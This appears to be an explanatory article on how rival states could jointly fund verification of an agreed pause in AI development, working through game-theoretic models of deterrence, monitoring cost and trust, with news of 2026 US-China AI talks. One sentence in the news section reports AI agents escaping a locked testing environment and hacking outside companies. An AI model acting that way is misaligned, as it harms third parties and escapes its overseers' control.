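# Jointly funded verification of AI development by rival parties

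## Why rivals would pay for a monitor, and where matters stand

Under jointly funded verification of AI development, rival states or companies pay together to check that each keeps to an agreed limit on its AI work. The limit could be a pause in training stronger models, a ceiling on computing power, or a set of tests that every model must pass before release. The idea comes from arms control, where hostile governments accepted weapons limits that each could verify. Its application to AI is new, and most of the theory comes from recent mathematical models that use illustrative numbers.

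### The gain from restraint and the pull of cheating

Two countries with leading AI programmes would both prefer a mutual pause to a race, because a race costs more and leaves less time to make the systems safe. But each would do better still by advancing in secret while the other pauses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) gives each country one of four payoffs, depending on whether each pauses or advances.

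| What happens, seen from one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered secret advance: it advances, the rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

In this example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split control evenly if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances alone takes all of it. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A catastrophe reduces the value of both survival and control to zero. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2, whatever happens afterwards.

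Gan says that these figures are inputs, that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and that the other national figures are also illustrative. The reasoning depends more on the order of the payoffs than on their size. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing gives the higher payoff either way, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same term to the AI companies' position.

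Each country gains 1.5 from a pause that holds, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and that is the most either would sensibly spend on making it hold. Of this gain, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Willingness to pay therefore depends on a belief about danger. A government that thought racing no more dangerous than pausing would expect to gain only 0.6, so it would have reason to spend much less on inspectors.

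How much danger a pause removes is uncertain. Gan also simulates the two programmes, starting from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. In the simulation, the global probability is 80% when both countries race and 27% when both pause for 12 months and continue safety research. The 27% figure assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country has built AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The result depends heavily on this assumption. With a 24-month mutual pause, the probability is 7% if the assumption holds and 79% if the second country continues to the same point with its weaker safety work. The payoffs in the table are separate assumptions, not results of this simulation.

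A promise to pause changes the payoffs only if cheating might be discovered. A country that learns in time of its rival's secret advance can restart its own programme, and the cheater then gets 1.0, the payoff from a race, instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the country that discovers the cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. An agreement can therefore hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each side no more than it gains from the pause.

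### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as a count of the chips in a data centre, a log of a training run or a satellite photograph. Verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping to the agreement. Enforcement is what the other party does about a breach, which in Gan's game means restarting its own development.

Arms control used nearly the same distinctions. As Gan recounts, a 1989 US government assessment of START, the strategic arms treaty that Washington and Moscow were then negotiating, distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Judging significance requires more than deciding whether someone broke a rule, since a real breach can be too small to matter.

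A joint fund can pay for monitoring and for people to judge the evidence, but each party remains responsible for enforcement. This limits what the fund can achieve. Even if monitoring reveals a secret advance, the party that cheated may still be better off than if it had complied, for instance when the discovery comes late or nobody acts on it.

The *prover* is the party whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the party or body that checks it. Two rival states each play both roles, so a government should expect to grant at home whatever access it demands abroad. Checking affects the payoffs through the *detection probability*, which is the chance that the verifier finds a secret advance in time to respond, so a discovery made after the cheater has pulled ahead counts as a miss.

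Much of what a verifier would look at is *compute*, by which Gan means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. A lab uses the same chips to serve its customers, to do research on stronger models and to do safety research. The pause in Gan's model forbids only the research on stronger models, so even a perfectly accurate count of chips would not settle whether a country complies. The verifier also has to learn something about what the chips are used for.

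States already monitor their rivals without their help, using satellites, signals intelligence and other sources known in arms control as *national technical means*. These are suited to detecting things visible from outside, such as a very large building with heavy power lines and cooling plant. They are probably much worse at distinguishing a forbidden training run from heavy customer traffic in the same building.

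### Why pay together

Each government could spend the money on its own intelligence services instead, and both will keep funding those services whatever agreement they sign. A joint monitor adds little where satellites could detect a breach.

Much of the evidence lies inside the rival's buildings, which a verifier can enter only with the rival's consent. Gan's test case is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. No intelligence service could do this regularly from outside. A government that lets foreign inspectors in will want the same rights in return, and probably a say over who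 the inspectors are and what they carry.

The result also has to persuade the side that did not produce it. If American intelligence alone reports a hidden Chinese data centre, Beijing can call the report a pretext, and Washington may refuse to show how it knows. A country that is complying also wants its rival to believe a clean result, because a rival in doubt may restart. Gan's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that every finding is truthful and public. One way to get closer to that assumption in practice is for both sides to choose, examine and pay for the equipment and procedures together.

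Joint funding could also save both sides money. A device that could tell declared computing work from undeclared work, without exposing the data behind it, would be as useful in a Chinese data centre as in an American one. If each side develops its own, both pay for the research, and each must still persuade the other to admit a device that the other did not help design.

The main argument against this comes from Coe and Vaynman, whose 2020 work Gan cites. They argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that assures a rival of compliance can itself threaten security. An inspector who can confirm that no forbidden training is under way may also learn how the permitted systems work, or which sites to attack in a war. Gan's monitoring cost counts only resources and omits this risk. So a state may be able to afford its share and still refuse inspection, and a cheaper monitor would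 not help unless it also revealed less.

Rivals can also pay for monitoring together without pooling their money. In Gan's game, the leading country proposes a common level of monitoring, the other accepts or refuses, and each then pays its own cost before either chooses whether to comply. A joint fund goes further, because the parties pay into it under agreed rules and spend the money on monitoring one another.

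### What a joint fund can buy

The money can fund research on monitoring tools. This needs no agreed limit and no access to anybody's data centre, and the results remain useful if the first round of talks fails. Research makes later monitoring cheaper or less intrusive, but it doesn't raise the probability of detecting violations until somebody installs the tools.

Installed equipment is a larger commitment. Sensors, sealed logging devices or secure rooms for inspectors have to be located at the prover's sites, so the parties must first agree on which sites are covered, who maintains the devices and what happens when one breaks. A country that leaves the agreement can also switch the devices off.

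The third option the parties could fund is a standing inspection body, with inspectors, analysts and rules about who may see what. It needs funding every year, and either party can leave it short of money by paying late. But unlike a sensor, its staff can interpret an odd result and ask a follow-up question.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Some of the public pressure for such tools came from inside the AI companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Axios reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, later said the company might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself.

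A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In it they ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures in early August, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signers want the means to slow development in case that ever becomes necessary, not a slowdown now. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI offers to contribute to work on such mechanisms if the US government leads it.

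The governments agreed to something narrower in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first exchange on AI that month. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, with its next exchange due by November (AFP, in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Beijing's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also includes the channel and a November round.

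An incident channel carries only what each side decides to tell the other, so neither side can use it to check what the other leaves out. It is also incomplete as a way to send warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

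Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to quotations in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the same testing methods and the alert channel. Neither account mentions either side checking whether the other keeps to a limit.

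Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), so it is unclear whether they will include verification.

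UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th or whether they discussed verification.

Researchers have addressed the subject more directly than officials have. Also on 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from China and the West. The paper examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check, sets out three complementary approaches to checking them, and discusses how the two countries could do research and development on verification that both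 would trust. Shih, Song and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

None of these accounts describes a jointly funded AI monitor. The channel and the dialogue have no announced inspectors, equipment or common budget, and Shih and colleagues treat workable arrangements as still to be found. An unannounced monitor could exist, but nothing in these accounts suggests one. The tools that the letter asks for and the shared research that the paper discusses are both part of the one thing rivals can fund before they agree on any limit.

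## How much monitoring an agreement needs and what each side will pay for it

Two countries negotiating a limit have to decide how much monitoring to buy. They need enough that neither does better by cheating, but not so much that the cost uses up what they gain from the agreement and one of them refuses to sign. Gan derives formulas for this minimum and maximum, and in the model an agreement can hold only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

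### How the game runs

The leading country proposes a *monitoring intensity*, m, which is the expected number of findings per month if one side is secretly advancing. If the other country refuses, both race. If it accepts and both pay, each then chooses whether to pause or advance without knowing the other's choice.

Detecting a secret advance helps only if it happens within the *response window*, w, the months a country has to find and answer the advance before its rival gets decisively ahead. Gan sets w at 12 months at the start of the pause, whichever country is advancing. For the weaker country, this is the time it would need to catch a leader that has stopped, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. For the leader, the 12 months are an assumption. The window for an advance by the weaker country shrinks as computing power grows, so the same monitoring is less effective later in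 the pause.

Findings arrive at random, at a constant average rate of m a month. The chance that none arrives during a window of w months is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718, so the detection probability is 1 − e^(−mw). With 0.05 findings a month and a 12-month window, the probability is about 45%. Doubling the monitoring intensity, m, to 0.1 findings a month raises it to about 70%, and each further increase of the same size adds less.

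### The deterrence threshold

A side's payoff is C if both sides show restraint, T if it advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond, R if both race, and S if it waits while the rival advances. In the example, C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

Take a country whose rival is complying. If it cheats and the monitor misses it, it gets T. If the monitor finds the cheating in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets R. On average, cheating therefore pays

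e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

and complying pays C. The country has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost is the same either way and drops out. Subtracting R from both sides, complying pays at least as well as cheating when

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Taking logarithms gives the *deterrence threshold*:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the example, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5, so ξ is 0.383. Dividing ξ by the 12-month window gives a threshold of 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, more than twice the window.

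The detection probability at the threshold is only about 32% because a country would lose more by being caught than it would gain by cheating successfully. Complying gives it a payoff of 2.5. Undetected cheating would raise that by 0.7, while detection would lower it by 1.5. Cheating therefore raises its expected payoff only if it goes undetected more than about 68% of the time.

So the monitor deters cheating even though it is not likely to catch it. A government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. It might cheat because it values control more than its rival had supposed, or because it expects to hide its work better than the monitor's designers expected. A state that wants protection in that case, as well as deterrence, needs a stricter standard. If it will tolerate at most a probability β that cheating succeeds, it needs m ≥ ln(1/β) / w. For β = 10%, this is 0.192 findings a month,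 six times the deterrence threshold.

### The participation limit

Each country also compares the agreement with having none. Let η (eta) be the cost of one unit of monitoring intensity, so that each country pays ηm. It will sign only if C − ηm is at least R, which gives the *participation limit*:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27 for both countries, so the limit is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Applying the formulas at four intensities shows how the two bounds relate. The last two columns assume that the rival complies.

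| Findings per month | Detection within 12 months | Cost to each country | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| 0.0319 (deterrence threshold) | 32% | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.0556 (participation limit) | 49% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.192 | 90% | 5.18 | −2.68 | −3.96 |

Each country gets 1.0 from a race with no agreement, so both would sign at the threshold, where each keeps 1.64. Any monitoring intensity between the threshold and the limit would also work, but both prefer the lowest because it costs least. Below the threshold, each country would do better by cheating if the other complied. Exactly at the threshold, cheating and complying give the same payoff, so a careful negotiator would ask for somewhat more monitoring.

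If the countries are equal, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating meets the maximum that leaves them better off than a race when the price η reaches 47. Above that price, no level of monitoring does both. If the countries differ, the agreement must still deter each one from cheating and leave each better off than a race, so one country may set the minimum and the other the maximum.

Stricter standards quickly become unaffordable in this example. Neither country will pay for more than a 49% chance of detecting a cheat. Reaching 90% on the same budget would require the price, η, to fall to about 7.8, less than a third of what the example assumes.

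That price is invented, and it looks high. At the threshold, monitoring costs each country 0.86, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on advancing its own AI programme. Inspectors, sensors and auditors would probably cost much less than a leading AI programme. If so, the participation limit might never bind, and the harder problem would be whether any affordable set of tools can reach the required detection probability. Nobody has measured how many findings a month a given number of inspectors or devices would produce.

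### When the threat to restart is believable

Detection deters cheating only if it has consequences for the cheater. If the country that complied would rather keep waiting than restart, the cheater gets 3.2 whether or not the monitor detects the cheating, so no amount of monitoring changes the cheater's choice.

In the example, a country that restarts development regains half of strategic control. That half is worth 2 to the country, but only if there is no catastrophe. A race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Development costs 0.6 more than pausing, and restarting also raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, which lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

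The threat to restart development stops being credible if a race is dangerous enough. With the other figures unchanged, the cost of restarting exceeds the gain once the risk of catastrophe in a race passes about 53%. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the simulated scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% probability of catastrophe. The gain from restarting is then only 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would not restart even after proof of cheating, and its rival would know that. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough. Until then, something else would have to hold the agreement together.

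When a race is less dangerous, governments have less reason to pay to avoid it. In a milder version of the scenario, a race carries a 28% risk, which is low enough to make the threat to restart it credible from the first day. But at the baseline price of monitoring, the agreement is barely supportable even at the start. This kind of monitored pause therefore works best when governments think a race is dangerous enough to pay to avoid, but would still join one if their rival cheated.

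### Why both countries may still race

Passing both tests makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each country expects the other to cheat. At the threshold, a country that pauses while its rival cheats has a 32% chance of detecting the cheating in time to restart and get 1.0, and a 68% chance of getting 0.6, for an average of 0.73. If it cheats too, it gets 1.0 for certain. Each country therefore does better by cheating, even with the monitor they have paid for. More monitoring raises this average, which still stays below 1.0.

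Paying in advance may help with these expectations. If two countries each pay 0.86 for monitoring and then both cheat, each ends up with 0.14, compared with 1.0 if they had refused the agreement. A government that signs therefore probably expects its rival to comply, and if monitoring is above the threshold, its best reply is to comply too. This argument is not part of Gan's proof, and it assumes that both governments reason carefully about what a signature implies. Signing is also a weaker signal when monitoring is cheaper, because a government that plans to race loses less by signing.

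### Reassurance instead of deterrence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic about how good verification has to be. It examines the case for an American race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. It starts from the two beliefs that would justify the race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect their survival. It argues that the same beliefs make the race disastrous. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people directing it could overpower their own country's institutions.

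If that is right, a state has no wish to build superintelligence even when its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. Each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race 1. A state that defects alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table fits the argument only if the second player's payoff comes first.)

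If a state thinks its rival will comply with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from complying and 1 + q from defecting. Complying is better when q is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but it illustrates their claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". A state needs less trust the worse a race is compared with restraint. They suggest that verification may mainly serve to create some initial trust, which would then grow as both sides complied with the treaty.

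In Gan's game, a country that is certain its rival will comply still gets 3.2 if its own cheating goes unanswered and 2.5 if it complies, so the monitor has to make cheating risky. In the trust dilemma, the monitor only has to show each side that the other is holding back. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a successful secret advance is worth.

An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much the required trust depends on that value. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead unless it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, which means more than 90% trust in China's restraint. Katzke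 and Futerman would also count war and domestic takeover among the dangers of going ahead, which lowers the required trust. But a government that discounts those dangers would want far better verification than the 11% figure suggests.

They also worry less about inspections exposing secrets. They think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and could be told apart from most civilian AI. They argue that the benefit of a treaty is so large that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them use far fewer chips.

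### Telling the two situations apart

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the American research organisation RAND derive a condition that separates the two situations. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. That country receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for risks such as misuse, loss of control or war.

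If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace has a smaller chance, x. By accelerating alone, a country therefore raises its own chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and a country that stays at the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a 20% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, to its expected payoff. If each country thinks the shared risk lowers its payoff by less than 1.8, each accelerates whatever the other does. If both think the reduction is larger, mutual caution and a race are both stable.

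The countries need a monitor that deters in the first case and one that reassures in the second, but they may not agree on which case they are in. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they list as a limitation of their model. If the Americans thought the shared cost was 3 and the Chinese thought it was 1, the same monitor would have to reassure the Americans and deter the Chinese.

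Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation will not work without ways to share information and verify commitments. But their model has no variable for verification or its price, so it cannot be used to work out how much verification to buy. It also assumes that the danger to both countries is the same whether one accelerates or both do. A country whose rival has accelerated therefore adds no danger by doing the same, so its threat to respond is always credible. This assumption rules out the credibility problem that arises in Gan's game when a race is very dangerous.

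### Speed of detection and the value of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat verification mainly as a question of speed. They study a proposed security processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To see whether an agreement built on such chips would last, they use three quantities. The first is the value of winning an AI race, U(W), measured against a value of 1 for continued cooperation. The second is P(doom), the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe. The third is P(W|D), the chance that the first country to defect goes on to win. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero, so an agreement is stable when

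U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Monitoring affects P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning. This chance stays close to 50% if the other side discovers the violation quickly, because the race is then nearly even, but it is much higher if the discovery comes late. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the chance is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think monitoring based on their chips could plausibly be fast enough to make such high odds very unlikely.

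This can be compared with Gan's 32% by assuming that a timely finding makes the race even and a missed violation guarantees the defector victory. The 74% ceiling then requires a detection probability of about 52%. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the requirement rises to 89%. Raising P(doom) to 33% brings it back to about 50%. How much a government wants to win therefore matters as much here as the quality of the equipment.

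Aarne and Petrie's figure for catastrophe has some evidence behind it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this because they are considering a race without coordination, and because the respondents probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a great power war. Their figure for the value of winning, U(W), is their own judgement. If states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, U(W) would be between 2 and 10, which could make agreements much harder to sustain.

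Their model includes no cost of monitoring, so it has no participation limit like Gan's. A country might still refuse to join because it is winning. Under the baseline figures, a leader with an 80% chance of victory would expect a payoff of 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from cooperating. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above roughly 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made cooperation worth more.

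Whether chips only report violations or block them also changes the risks. If chips only report what they have done, a country can respond at once to its rival's violation, because its own chips are still unrestricted. But the agreement could then collapse very suddenly and dangerously. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating harder, but if one country finds a way around the block, its rival remains bound and the cheater gains a larger lead.

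In their appendix, Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable at any speed of detection once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W), the value of winning, is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not the 67% given by the printed formula. When U(W) is above 2, the printed threshold is too low, which makes agreements look more stable than they are. The 74% example does not depend on this formula.

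They also acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival state as no better than destruction. A government that prefers losing to extinction has more reason to risk a race, especially if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 32% figure depends on payoffs that nobody can measure, and it is sensitive to the value placed on strategic control. Gan sets that value at 4, where survival is worth 1. If control is worth 10, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises to 54%. The gain from cooperating also rises, so both countries would still pay for the monitoring. If control is worth less than 2, neither country gains by cheating even if the other doesn't respond, so no deterrence is needed.

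Between 2 and about 2.7, the result is worse than it is below or above that range. Control is valuable enough to cheat for, but not valuable enough for the victim to restart a dangerous race over it. The threat to restart the race therefore fails, and monitoring at any price cannot deter cheating. Two governments could be on opposite sides of these boundaries without knowing it, and neither would have much reason to reveal its true values in a negotiation.

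The payoff from successful cheating is open to doubt for another reason. The game gives all strategic control to a country that gets ahead without a response from its rival, but in Gan's simulation, a weaker country that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader and still doesn't finish first. The leader waits out the whole 36-month pause, restarts, and reaches the final stage of AI development at month 39.6, ahead of its rival. The 3.2 payoff therefore makes sense for the weaker country only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country could use it before either side finished. If only finishing first matters, the weaker country would gain much less from cheating and would need less deterrence.

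Another assumption is that every finding is true and public. Real monitors raise false alarms, and a false alarm can end a pause that both sides are keeping. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this happens and a race follows. Complying is then worth 2.35 on average instead of 2.5. The deterrence threshold rises from 0.0319 to 0.0407 findings a month, and the participation limit falls from 0.0556 to 0.05. At a chance of about 16% the two bounds meet, and above that no agreement passes both tests. Buying a more sensitive monitor therefore doesn't help if most of its extra findings are false alarms.

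The game also has a single round of decisions, so a cheater cannot later stop and its victim cannot respond with a warning or a limited penalty. Governments that expect to deal with each other for years might have further reasons to comply. Abraham and colleagues analyse a repeated version of their game in which AGI may arrive in any round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the threat that the other side will accelerate permanently can keep each country cautious, as long as mutual caution brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. They don't estimate those returns, and the income from faster AI development could easily make mutual acceleration more profitable. The threat also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

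Repetition helps less when both sides know which round is last. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side then cheats in the last round because the other has no later chance to retaliate. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A pause with a published end date, such as the 2040 restart in Plan A, may have this weakness, so it would have to rely more on monitoring to deter cheating.

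Some of the omissions make the threshold too low. The game settles the risk of catastrophe at the end and counts late losses as heavily as early ones. Gan notes that if disaster could strike earlier, or if governments cared less about the distant future, a late finding would hurt the cheater less and deterrence would need more monitoring. The game also assumes governments care only about average payoffs. A government that could not tolerate a 68% chance of successful cheating would want more monitoring than the threshold, even if the averages were in its favour.

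The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output himself. The two tests need only a few lines of algebra, which a reader can confirm with a calculator. The 12-month window is an input, so no calculation can confirm it. The 6.1-month delay before the threat to restart becomes credible and the rate at which the weaker country's window shrinks come from a much longer simulation. To check those two results, a reader has to run the model, and Gan has put a browser version online.

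## Whether partial funding buys anything

Two countries may agree to monitor each other and then raise only part of the money that deterrence requires. They could run a smaller monitoring program, put the money into research, or wait until they can raise the rest. A smaller program might deter nobody, deter some rivals, or even prolong a race, depending on what each country believes about the other and where the money goes.

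### Half the threshold

In Gan's example, deterrence needs 0.0319 findings a month, which costs each country 0.86. Gan doesn't work out what happens if the countries fund only half of that, but under his formulas the chance of detecting a secret advance within 12 months falls from 32% to about 17%. Cheating on a rival that complies then has an expected payoff of 0.826 × 3.2 + 0.174 × 1.0, or 2.82, compared with 2.5 for complying. Each country does better by cheating, just as it would with no monitor. Both race, and after spending 0.43 on monitoring, each ends up with 0.57, compared with 1.0 without an agreement.

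Governments that foresaw this outcome would refuse to sign, but they could still reach it by accident because nobody knows how many findings a given sum will buy. If they pay the full 0.86 and the monitor works half as well as they expected, both race and each keeps only 0.14. If only one country knows about the fault, it cheats and gets 1.96 on average, while the country that trusts the monitor gets −0.19.

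The loss depends on the price of monitoring. At a tenth of Gan's price, half a monitor would cost each country 0.04. This waste would hardly matter, but the monitor would deter no better.

The calculation also assumes that the fund is the only source of findings. Each country has its own satellites and spies, which may already find some secret advances. If they supply findings at half the threshold rate, a fund that supplies the other half brings the detection probability to 32%, and half funding is enough. This holds only if the two sources find different things and intelligence findings carry as much weight as the fund's.

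### A rival whose temptation is unknown

The result for half funding is so stark partly because the example gives the rival one exact payoff, 3.2, for an unanswered secret advance. A real government would have to guess this payoff. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.9, a range centered on 3.2. With the other figures unchanged, half funding deters the rival if its payoff is below 2.82, which has about a 23% chance of being true. Full funding has a 50% chance of deterring the rival.

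The table gives the results at other levels of funding, again calculated from Gan's formulas. Its last column is for a country that will pause whatever its rival does, perhaps because it considers its own next model too dangerous, but will restart if it finds its rival cheating.

| Funding as a share of the threshold | Detection within 12 months | Possible rivals deterred | Cost to each country | Payoff to a country that pauses regardless |
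|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 9% | 11% | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 17% | 23% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 25% | 36% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 32% | 50% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 172% | 48% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.02 |

Every increase in funding is worth its cost to this country, even at Gan's high price, because a little monitoring creates a small chance that its rival will comply, and without monitoring there is none. A country that is willing to race gets 1.0 without any agreement, so an agreement benefits it only at the very top of the table, where the monitor deters even the most tempted rival.

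These percentages also assume that the rival expects the other country to comply. If each country is equally unsure about the other, each one's doubt increases the other's. At full funding, a country might start by assuming that its rival has a 50% chance of complying. Pausing is then the better choice only if its own payoff from a secret advance is below 2.8, which is true of 21% of the range. Its rival can make the same calculation, so it expects compliance with a probability of only 21%. At that level of trust, pausing isn't the better choice anywhere in the range, so both race. Under this reasoning, some compliance remains only when monitoring is about 43% above the threshold.

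Partial funding helps when one side's restraint is certain and only the other side's motives are in doubt. Two governments that are each uncertain about the other need more monitoring than Gan's threshold.

### Partial inspection and partial funding

Partial funding can look safer than it is because many inspection systems work while checking only a sample. The theory behind these systems is the *inspection game*, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes as a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether another party meets a legal obligation it may have an interest in violating.

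*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspectors in Munich. Suppose, with invented prices, that a fare costs €3, a fine €60 and each check €1.50. Passengers stop paying if nobody checks, but checking wastes money if everybody pays, so in equilibrium both sides act at random. Inspectors check 5% of passengers, the fare divided by the fine, because at that rate a passenger expects to lose as much by dodging as by paying. Passengers dodge 2.5% of the time, the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks.

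In this example, checking 5% of passengers is enough to keep almost everyone honest. But if the transport company halves its checks to 2.5% and passengers know it, dodging the fare costs €1.50 on average and a ticket costs €3, so nobody who cares only about money buys one. Gan's threshold is also a form of partial inspection, since it leaves a 68% chance of missing a cheat. Halving the threshold has the same effect as halving the ticket checks.

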